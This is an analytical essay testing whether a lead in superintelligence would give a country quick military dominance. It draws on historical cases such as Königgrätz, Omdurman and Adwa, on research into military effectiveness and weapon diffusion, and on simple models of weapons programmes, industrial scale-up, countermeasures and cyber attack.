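The final campaigns were far shorter than the preparation for them. The coalition fought Iraq for six weeks with a force that had taken more than 100 times as long to build. Afonso captured Malacca in a month, using ships and skills that Portugal had spent 90 years developing. Counting only the fighting greatly understates how long it took to turn a lead into a victory.

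Bigger leads did not bring safer or larger gains. Cortés almost lost his whole army in one night despite an enormous lead, while the Portuguese kept their ports for a century with a modest one. The atomic bomb was a greater jump in destructive power than steel or stealth, but it brought the smallest gains.

In Iraq, Mexico and Peru, the winners also had strong allies and a weakened opponent. A historian could therefore attribute all three victories mainly to technology, to allies or to the enemy's weakness, and five cases are too few to show which mattered most.

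The nuclear monopoly differs from the other cases because the opponent was already working on the same weapon and was only a few years behind. In the other cases, the gap had opened up over centuries or came from one side being much richer. A race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would look more like the nuclear race, the case in which the leader gained least.

### Whether the essays cherry-picked their cases

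Kokotajlo expected readers to accuse him of choosing only successes. He replied that three conquerors from one small region and period had beaten three separate empires, and that dozens of less successful ones had followed, which he thought was too much for coincidence. He accepted that history has many spectacular conquerors, such as Alexander the Great and Genghis Khan, and that any one of them might have been gifted or lucky. To support his claim that there were few failures, he pointed out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that there was no second region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed.

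The first part of this defence is reasonable, because a cluster of conquests suggests a common cause, but that cause need not be a small technological lead. The cluster is also weaker evidence than three independent successes would be, because Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, as Kokotajlo himself says.

The claim about failures is wrong. Besides the wars against the Mapuche and Chichimeca, and Afonso's defeat at Aden, there were disasters in Florida and Morocco:

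- Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. Four of them reached Mexico eight years later.
- Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca, took more than 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States between 1539 and 1543. He died on the way, about half his men survived, and they conquered nothing.
- In 1578 King Sebastian of Portugal invaded Morocco, which had guns and cavalry of its own. He died in the battle of Alcácer Quibir, and the Moroccans killed or captured nearly all his army.

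Leaving these people out removes many of the opponents who were hardest to conquer. Kokotajlo could answer that none of these people faced a great empire, but that is a poor reason to leave them out.

These omissions weaken Kokotajlo's argument less than Aschenbrenner's. Kokotajlo concluded only that a small force can "occasionally" conquer a large region, and one genuine example is enough to show that. Aschenbrenner predicts what a lead in superintelligence would do, so he needs to know how often leads succeed.

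Nobody can work that out from a list of successes. Suppose a writer finds five wars in which a technological lead brought quick dominance. The following numbers are invented, but either column could lie behind the same list:

| | Leads usually work | Leads seldom work |
|---|---|---|
| Wars in which one side had a large lead | 6 | 50 |
| Quick dominance by that side | 5 | 5 |
| Success rate | 83% | 10% |

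Even a success rate for countries with a lead would not be enough to judge whether the lead helped, because it would have to be compared with the rate for countries without one. If both groups won quickly in 10% of their wars, the leads in the right-hand column would have made no difference.

Sceptics about technology make the same mistake. In *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (The Dupuy Institute, 2018), the military historian Trevor Dupuy lists eight twentieth-century cases in which better soldiers succeeded against an enemy whose weapons were at least as advanced. One is Germany's fight against the Soviet Union in the Second World War, which Germany lost.

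A fairer test would begin with a list of leads and then find out what happened in each. Hariri and Wingender's *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816 2023* is a starting point for such a list, since it records when countries adopted 29 kinds of weapons technology. The five leads below also date from between 1816 and 2023. They are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to give a success rate, but they include failures.

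### Two quick victories

In 1866 Prussia beat Austria in about seven weeks. Prussian infantry had the needle gun, a rifle that loaded from the back. A soldier could fire it about five times a minute and reload it lying down. The Austrians had muzzle-loaders, which fired perhaps two shots a minute and were awkward to load except standing up. At Königgrätz on 3 July, each side had more than 200,000 men. Prussia lost about 9,000 and Austria about 44,000, nearly half of them prisoners.

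Prussia's defeat of Austria in 1866 is a better example than most of those in the essays, because the two armies were similar in size and came from neighbouring great powers. But Prussia had adopted the needle gun in 1841, so fielding and exploiting it took 25 years. Austria had also watched it work in 1864, when the two countries fought Denmark together, and still relied on bayonet charges. Austrian artillery was better than Prussia's. In 1870 the Prussians and their German allies beat France, although the French had a newer rifle with about twice the range. The needle gun explains much of the slaughter at Königgrätz, but it was not the only reason Prussia kept winning.

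The other quick victory was at **Omdurman**, near Khartoum, on 2 September 1898. General Herbert Kitchener led about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers against about 52,000 men of the Mahdist state, which ruled most of Sudan. Kitchener had artillery, gunboats, magazine rifles and Maxim guns, the first fully automatic machine guns. The Mahdists had some rifles, but many were old and in poor condition. Most of the Mahdist army attacked across open ground in daylight. About 11,000 Mahdists died in a few hours, compared with 48 of Kitchener's soldiers.

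The Mahdist state collapsed, and Britain controlled Sudan until 1956. Kitchener's campaign had taken two and a half years, much of it spent building a railway across the desert to supply his army. Fifteen years earlier, an Egyptian army of about 10,000 under a British officer, William Hicks, had marched against the Mahdists with artillery and machine guns. It ran short of water in unfamiliar country, and the Mahdists killed almost all of its men.

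### Adwa, the Dreadnought and the tank

Italy expected to conquer Ethiopia as other Europeans were conquering the rest of Africa. On 1 March 1896, about 17,700 Italian and Eritrean soldiers with 56 artillery pieces attacked an Ethiopian army near Adwa. The emperor, Menelik II, had roughly 100,000 men and about 40 artillery pieces. Most of his men had rifles, because he had been importing them for more than a decade, partly from Italy when the two countries were allies. The Italian brigades lost contact with one another in the mountains, and the Ethiopians defeated them separately. About 6,000 of Italy's soldiers died, and in October Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence.

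Adwa was fought only two and a half years before Omdurman, and the African army was the larger one in both battles, but the Ethiopians won and the Mahdists lost. The rifles Ethiopia had bought before the war were a large part of the difference, though Menelik also had more than five times as many men as the Italians, while the Mahdists had only twice as many as Kitchener. Rifles were not enough when Italy came back in 1935 with aircraft, tanks and poison gas, and it took the capital in seven months.

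HMS Dreadnought, which joined the Royal Navy in December 1906, had ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four. Its turbines also made it about three knots faster. It made every older battleship second-rate, including those of Britain, which had the most. Germany laid down its first comparable ship in July 1907, and it entered service in October 1909.

Britain's lead in the new design therefore lasted less than three years. By then it had only four of the new battleships and three similarly armed battlecruisers, too few to replace its older fleet. Britain stayed ahead by building more ships, and in August 1914 its main fleet had about 20 dreadnoughts to Germany's 13. That was enough to keep the German fleet mostly in port, but this advantage came from years of spending rather than the head start of 1906.

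Britain also used the first tanks, on 15 September 1916 during the Battle of the Somme. It had 49, and many broke down before they reached the enemy. At Cambrai in November 1917, nearly 400 fighting tanks helped British troops break through the German trenches and advance up to eight kilometres in a day. The Germans recovered most of the ground within three weeks.

Germany built only about 20 tanks, but it found cheaper ways to counter Allied ones: armour-piercing bullets, wider trenches, field guns fired directly at the tanks and, in 1918, an anti-tank rifle. Breakdowns were at least as serious a problem for the British. They sent more than 400 tanks into action at Amiens on 8 August 1918, and four days later only six were fit to fight. Tanks contributed to the Allied victory, but it came 26 months after their first battle, and a naval blockade, better artillery methods and the arrival of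 the American army also contributed. In 1940 Germany had fewer tanks than France and Britain combined, but used them to defeat France in six weeks.

### What the statistics show

In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle tried to test theories of victory on more than a few chosen wars. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) describes the theories he compared. Some predict that the side with more people, money or weapons will win. Two other kinds are based on technology. In one, the weapons of a period help attackers or defenders in general, as machine guns helped defenders. In the other, the side with more advanced weapons has the advantage, as Aschenbrenner assumes.

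Biddle thought all of these theories neglected force employment, meaning how an army uses what it has. He argued that by 1918 the best armies had learned to survive modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, and moving in small groups while other troops fired to pin the enemy down. They also defended in depth and kept reserves. He called these methods the "modern system". He therefore expected new weapons to widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, as he had argued about the Gulf War. The system is hard to adopt. Owens (2006), in *Transformation*, gives the example of an autocrat who will not trust junior officers to act on their own.

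Biddle tested the theory in three ways:

1. He studied three operations in detail. In March 1918 Germany attacked in conditions that should have favoured the defenders, and broke through. In July 1944 Britain attacked in Normandy with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had, and failed. The third was the Gulf War.
2. He ran statistical tests on three databases of wars and battles. His theory fitted all three better than theories based on numbers or technology did.
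3. He used the computer reruns of 73 Easting.

He also reported that the usual measures of military strength were "no better than coin flips" at predicting results. Most of those measures count troops, money, population or industry, so the finding has more to do with size than with technological leads. There are also few wars to test them on, with only 46 wars between states in one standard database for the twentieth century. Coin flips would pick the winner in 23 of them on average, and a measure that was right 60% of the time would pick about 28. Chance often moves such a count by three or four, so even a useful measure could do no better than coin flips on this sample.

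The case studies also have limited relevance to AI. In 1918 and 1944 the two sides had broadly similar technology, so those battles cannot show what happens when one side is a generation ahead. The coalition was a generation ahead in the Gulf War, but every theory predicted that it would win, so its victory does not favor one theory over another. The databases do not record tactics, so Biddle had to infer the effect of force employment from other variables.

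Biddle also acknowledged that he left out naval war, guerrilla war, nuclear weapons and the bombing of civilians, and that he covered only wars since about 1900. The Gulf War is therefore the only one of the five precedents within his scope. He also pointed out that governments may settle a dispute peacefully when they can all see who would win. If so, the biggest leads are missing from the data because no war followed, and the tests would understate what a lead can do.

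Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, argues that material strength predicts victory well if it includes wealth per person as well as total resources. He examined hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987 and found that the more developed side consistently fought better, soldier for soldier. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), income per head was the best single predictor in 381 battles. But rich countries usually have better schools, roads and factories as well as better weapons, so these findings do not isolate the effect of technology. They also don't show whether a few years' lead in one technology would help a country as much as being generally richer.

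Other researchers reach different conclusions. Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, found that education, culture and good relations between soldiers and civilian leaders mattered a great deal. Beckley found that education and culture stopped mattering once he took development into account. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and military capability, and found that relative military capability most strongly and reliably predicted victory in wars between states.

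Part of the disagreement comes from confusing success in battle with victory in war. Owens objects that Biddle's theory explains who fights better in an operation, but the better army can still lose the war. Germany's success in March 1918 did not prevent its defeat that November. In a long war, numbers and industry have more time to affect the outcome. The result of the war matters more to a government hoping to dominate its rivals, so Biddle's work is better evidence that a lead can fail in battle than that material strength is unimportant.

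### How fast rivals copy a weapon

The length of a lead depends partly on how easily others can adopt the same weapon. In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that this depends on two things. One is how much each unit of the weapon costs and whether anyone sells it commercially. The other is how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it well. He studied aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, Dreadnought-era battleships and suicide bombing.

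His theory fits the cases here fairly well. Rifles were cheap, dealers sold them and an existing army could use them, so Ethiopia caught up without much industry. Dreadnoughts were very expensive but suited navies that already had battleships, and Germany had the money and the shipyards. Tanks required new units and new tactics, and the army that had reorganized most successfully around them by 1940 had not invented them. Precision strike was expensive and required years of reorganization, which helps explain why the American advantage lasted so long.

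Historians have often assumed that weapons are easy to copy. FPRI's *War and Technology* (2007) argues that technological superiority has seldom lasted because any weapon used in war will fall into enemy hands. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) argues instead that modern weapons have become too complex to copy from plans, stolen files or even a captured example. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Engineers learn how to make those parts work together through years of trial and error, and much of what they learn never gets written down.

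Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's imitation of British battleships with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany needed less than three years to put its first dreadnought into service. The F-22 entered service in 2005. Despite years of espionage, China didn't put its J-20 into service until 2017, at first with engines of Russian design, and Gilli and Gilli doubted that it performed as well as the F-22. China has since built hundreds of J-20s and fitted them with its own engines, so the American lead is shrinking, but it has lasted far longer than Britain's did.

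This is good evidence that leads in complicated hardware can last a decade or more. It is weaker evidence that such leads bring dominance, because a rival can counter a weapon without copying it. China's missiles can threaten the airfields that F-22s fly from, and Germany stopped British tanks without building many of its own. The argument also has little bearing on software, which is far easier to copy.

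### When a lead did bring quick dominance

Four conditions recur in the quick victories, though anyone who draws them from so few cases should treat them as hypotheses.

First, the winner had finished building and training its force before the decisive battle. Prussia had used its rifle for 25 years, and the coalition had practised for a decade. Britain, by contrast, sent tanks into battle in 1916 before it had enough of them or knew how to use them. Cortés is a partial exception because he built his ships and most of his alliance during the war. His weapons, however, were old, and his men knew them well.

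The winner's tactics also suited its weapons. The Dupuy Institute quotes Dupuy's view that such a match has been very rare. He counted only six systems in military history in which weapons and tactics matched well enough for an army to win decisively with few losses.

Second, the loser did not use a countermeasure that was available to it. Iraqi crews could have dug their tanks in, and Austria could have bought breech-loading rifles. The Mahdist commanders at Omdurman discussed a night attack, which would have made Kitchener's guns much less effective, but decided to wait for daylight.

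Third, the loser had something the winner could destroy or seize quickly, such as an army massed in the open, a capital or an emperor. Where no such target existed, as among the Chichimeca, even a very large lead was followed by decades of fighting.

Fourth, the loser could not take away anything the winner valued more than victory. Saddam Hussein's Scud missiles failed to bring Israel into the Gulf War. Stalin's army, by contrast, could have taken Western Europe.

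## Whether AI could shorten the time between a lead and a usable force

The armies of the past took decades to build because people did the research, ran the factories and trained the crews. The best reply to the historical objections is that if AI took over most of that work, the old timescales would be a poor guide to how long a military programme would take.

Physical work is the obvious obstacle to building a force faster. Aschenbrenner once expected robotics to be a major source of delay but changed his mind. He thinks the hardware is nearly good enough and the main problem is software, because no record of robot movements compares with the internet data that language models learned from. He thinks hundreds of millions of AI researchers could probably solve that problem. He still allows for a few years of delay, because physical tests are slow and people would need time to build the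 first robots.

He also points out that economic growth has sped up before. The economist Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled every 58 years in the period that began around 1730, and every 15 years in the one that began around 1903. That was roughly a fourfold acceleration, but a century of military progress in less than a decade would require more than a tenfold one.

### Why a short lead might be worth more

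Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, made the case for short leads five years before Aschenbrenner. Paul Christiano had said that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted this and reasoned as follows:

1. Several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910.
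2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, three years or even four months will open up the same gap.
3. Technology projects often have leads of that length, and a secretive AI project could keep one.

He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

No country gained a 30-year lead over all the others during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo argued that this was because an entire economy cannot keep secrets for that long. Britain tried to keep its inventions in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them past customs. An AI project would need to keep its secrets for only a few years, and he saw no reason to expect spying to become ten times faster just because research did.

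The third step contains a mistake, which Kokotajlo later acknowledged. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival discovers ten a year, so the rival is three years behind. If both work ten times as fast, the rival needs less than four months to find the same 30 ideas, and the leader would need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead. It could find them if its progress comes mostly from its own discoveries. But if most progress comes from published work that both sides can use, the lead gets shorter as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo still thinks a short lead is worth more when progress is faster.

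The first step has a different problem, because it compares finished forces. Germany in 1939 had tanks, aircraft and trained crews, but a country whose AI has just done 30 years' worth of weapons research has only the designs. The comparison holds only if building, testing and training also go 10 to 100 times faster.

### A model of a weapons programme

A simple formula separates research from everything else. Take a programme that would normally last 20 years:

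programme length = 20s/k + 20(1 − s)/m

Here *s* is the share of the programme that is research, *k* is how many times faster AI makes the research, and *m* is how many times faster everything else goes, including production, testing and training.

Suppose research takes up 40% of a 20-year programme and AI makes the research ten times faster. The eight years of research shrink to 0.8, but the other 12 years remain, so the programme takes 12.8 years. If the other work also goes twice as fast, the programme takes 6.8 years.

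Dividing 20 by the new length gives the speed-up of the whole programme. Multiplying this speed-up by the AI lead gives the military-technology lead. The last column shows the result for an AI lead of two years.

| Research share (*s*) | Research speed-up (*k*) | Speed-up of the rest (*m*) | Programme length | Overall speed-up | Worth of a two-year AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 1 | 12.8 years | 1.6 | 3 years |
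| 0.4 | 100 | 1 | 12.1 years | 1.7 | 3 years |
| 0.7 | 10 | 1 | 7.4 years | 2.7 | 5 years |
| 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 6.8 years | 2.9 | 6 years |
| 0.4 | 10 | 5 | 3.2 years | 6.3 | 13 years |
| 0.4 | 10 | 10 | 2 years | 10 | 20 years |

The speed of everything outside research matters most. Making research 100 times faster instead of ten saves only about nine months, while doubling the speed of the rest saves six years. A two-year AI lead would become the 20-year gap Aschenbrenner describes only if the factories, test ranges and training schools also worked ten times as fast. With a three-year lead, they would have to work about five and a half times as fast.

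The 40% research share is an assumption, because the share depends on whether a programme ends with the first usable aircraft or the whole fleet. Research and demonstration took five of the nine years before the F-117 entered service (56%), but only five of the 16 years before the last one was delivered (31%).

Current weapons programmes suggest that research may take up more of the time than the schedules imply. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, puts the average time for a major American programme to deliver a capability at more than 12 years, up from the year before. The Pentagon also has a fast track that is supposed to take five years, but between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes on it started with technology that was not ready. Part of the later delay in testing or production is therefore unfinished research, which AI could shorten.

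The formula also leaves out the choice of weapon. A country that could design almost any weapon would have good reason to pick one that existing factories could make and that needed no trained crew. Small autonomous drones fit that description much better than stealth bombers.

### How fast factories could grow

War economies show how much production can speed up without AI. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, compared the annual growth of several weapons before and after a sudden rise in demand. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many times faster output reached any given multiple, such as ten times its starting level. (FPV drones are small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera.)

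| Product | Annual growth before | Annual growth after | How many times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 4.6 |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 2.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 2.3 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.6 |

So *m* = 2 looks modest for production, and a factor of four or five has a precedent. But wartime governments were mostly making more of the weapons that already existed. The United States took four years to create a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge sums of public money.

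Denain and Rivière also estimate what the world could produce by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became far more useful at the end of 2027. They consider 100 to 200 million drones a year achievable, compared with about 16 million in 2025, and think a billion would be hard to reach. For humanoid robots, which need many high-precision gears, 1.5 to 3 million a year looks clearly achievable. Under these assumptions, Aschenbrenner's "billions of drones" would take more than three years. The assumptions are cautious, though, because human managers stay in charge and robots do not yet build other robots.

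Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, removes both limits. He assumes AI that can do any work a person can do, including operating machinery, and asks how fast an economy without human workers could grow. US government tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for instance, buys electricity, ore and machining. He uses these tables to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries together could reproduce themselves, robots included, using 2017 production methods. He finds that they could double their output in about a year, or in well under two years when construction time is included.

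Today's economy grows far more slowly than a robot economy would because it cannot manufacture workers. Extra factories would stand empty, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. In a robot economy, reinvesting much more would be profitable. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks if it worked around the clock. Even if a robot economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

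Binder's conclusion that a two-year head start would mean four times the production holds only once both economies are doubling every year. Growth would be slower at first. In his model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. On that path, a country two years ahead of an otherwise equal rival would have about 1.4 times as much electricity after four years and twice as much after six. A large advantage in output would therefore come too late to help much in a war in the first few years.

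The two sides might not build at the same speed either. Denain and Rivière find that a new factory can take as little as six to nine months in China but two years or more in most Western countries. Suppose the United States completes a weapon design a year before China does, and each country starts building a factory as soon as its design is ready. The Chinese factory could open 18 to 21 months after the American design is finished, while the American one would take at least 24, so China would start production first. The United States could avoid this by converting existing car plants, which takes six to ten months.

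Aschenbrenner recognized that China was building faster than the United States. He noted that in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, and he worried that, with stolen algorithms, it would outbuild the United States. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, ask whether authoritarian governments could achieve industrial dominance even if they lost the race to human-level AI. If they could, a lead in AI might not produce a lead in weapons.

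### What a rival could do with similar AI

A rival that gets similar AI a year or two later can use it to find the cheapest way to make the leader's force useless, rather than copy that force.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed this race in the context of nuclear weapons in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025. Winter-Levy thought the outcome would depend on whether the leader turned AI progress into an advantage faster than the threatened countries could adapt. This reasoning also applies beyond nuclear weapons.

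Many of the adaptations they described need little technology. A government can hang nets over roads, build dummy missile launchers, or drive the real ones faster so that an attacker has more ground to search. It can also hide its submarines by playing recordings of submarine noise through underwater loudspeakers. The attacker can improve its sensors in response, so neither side's advantage is permanent.

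If the rival waits for its own AI before it starts on a countermeasure, the usable window becomes:

usable window = AI lead + time to field the countermeasure − leader's fielding time

If the countermeasure takes one year and the AI lead is one to three years, the leader must field its force within two to four years of getting the AI. In the model above, if research makes up 40% of the process and goes ten times as fast, everything else would have to go about four to ten times as fast. That is possible on Binder's assumptions, but even a speedup of about four times is close to the best wartime case in the table.

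Two invented examples show how the result can go either way. The AI lead is two years in both.

In the first, the leader builds software that finds a rival's mobile missile launchers in satellite images. Winter-Levy thought AI was well suited to this, because the United States probably collects more data than its analysts can read, and countries show off their launchers in parades. The leader needs nine months to build the software and train its crews. The rival notices nothing, since no new satellites or factories appear. After 24 months it gets similar AI, tries it on its own launchers and discovers how visible they are. It needs three more months to put decoys in place. The window is 24 + 3 − 9 = 18 months.

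In the second case, the leader decides to build a missile shield with thousands of interceptors. Its AI completes the design in six months, but building the factories takes two years and production another 18 months, so the shield is ready after four years. The rival can see the factories going up. After two years its own AI designs decoy warheads, and it fits them to its missiles within a year. The window is 24 + 12 − 48 = −12 months, so the shield never works as intended.

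The positive result depends heavily on secrecy. If a spy told the rival about the launcher software in the fourth month, the rival could close the window by spending five months moving its launchers and putting out decoys, which would not require advanced AI.

### Cyber attack as the fast route

Hacking needs hardly any production, so nearly all the work is research, and *k* matters far more than *m*. Hacking is therefore the strongest example for Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be enough.

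According to Binder, AI models have become so good at hacking that the United States temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

An attacker still has to find a flaw in the target's software, write code that exploits it, get the code into the right network and keep it hidden until the attack begins. AI could greatly speed up the first two steps. Getting the code into the network can take much longer, because many military networks have no internet connection and someone may have to bribe an employee or tamper with equipment before it is delivered.

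The defender can also use AI to find flaws, and a repair is as easy to copy as an attack, but installing the repair on thousands of old military computers takes longer. If the leader needed three months to prepare an attack, and its rival got similar AI after a year and then took six months to secure its networks, the leader would have 15 months in which to attack. The rival could shorten that period by disconnecting its most important systems.

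Testing is a bigger problem than speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani told Rodriguez that nobody can rehearse a cyber campaign or a first strike against the real target. An attacker can practise on a copy if it knows what to copy. The United States and Israel reportedly tested the Stuxnet worm on centrifuges like Iran's before it wrecked roughly 1,000 of Iran's around 2009. The worm targeted a single plant with equipment they knew well, and Iran soon replaced the machines. A superintelligence might build much better copies, but it would still have to guess about any part of the network it had not seen.

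The uncertainty matters most against a country with nuclear weapons. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, too deep for bombs to reach, so hacking the networks that carry launch orders may be the most plausible way to stop a nuclear response. But the attack would have to work everywhere at once. If it stopped 95% of 600 warheads, 30 would remain. Lalwani imagined telling the president that an AI system knew the position of every Chinese nuclear weapon, and doubted that he would be sure enough to act on it. A government that feared such an attack could also let local commanders launch on their own if they lost contact with the capital.

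A successful cyber attack might also achieve less than the attacker hopes. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some the Ukrainian army relied on. The Ukrainians switched to other links and held Kyiv. Superhuman hackers could do far more damage, but the attacker would still need forces ready to exploit the confusion before it passed. Harmon's committee made the same point about atomic bombs in 1949.

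If those forces won the war, the attacker would still have to rule the country or make it obey. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States lost the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite clear technological superiority. Robot soldiers and police might make an occupation much cheaper, so these defeats are weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner's scenario than against hacking alone. But building the robots would involve the production delays that hacking was supposed to avoid.

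### Current evidence on leads and research speed

A rough measure of an AI lead is how long a follower takes to match a model the leader has released. In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged that a Chinese model, Yi-Large, had matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release. He also thought better algorithms might soon give American companies an advantage equal to 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. At his estimated rate of algorithmic progress, roughly threefold a year, that would be a lead of two to four years, provided nobody stole the algorithms.

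The gap between released models can overstate or understate the real gap. A company may have a much better system that it has not released, and a follower may do well on public tests without matching the leader at research. The gap between released models also does not show how soon either government could use the AI for weapons.

Better evidence exists on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic assessed this for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026, and found that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers and did not reach its threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. The company judged Opus 5 about as good at AI research as another of its models, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic was assessing its own products, so outsiders have reason to want these judgements checked.

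They can be reconciled with Binder's observation that researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code. The same arithmetic that limits weapons programmes applies here. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the researcher would work at most twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before.

The gap between AI models and the speed of AI research don't measure how quickly weapons can be developed. Weapons engineers might gain less from AI than AI researchers do because they spend more time waiting for physical tests, or they might gain more if AI helped them avoid failed designs. If AI doubled the speed of weapons research and changed nothing else, the 20-year programme in the model would take 16 years, and a two-year AI lead would equal two and a half years of weapons development at the original pace.
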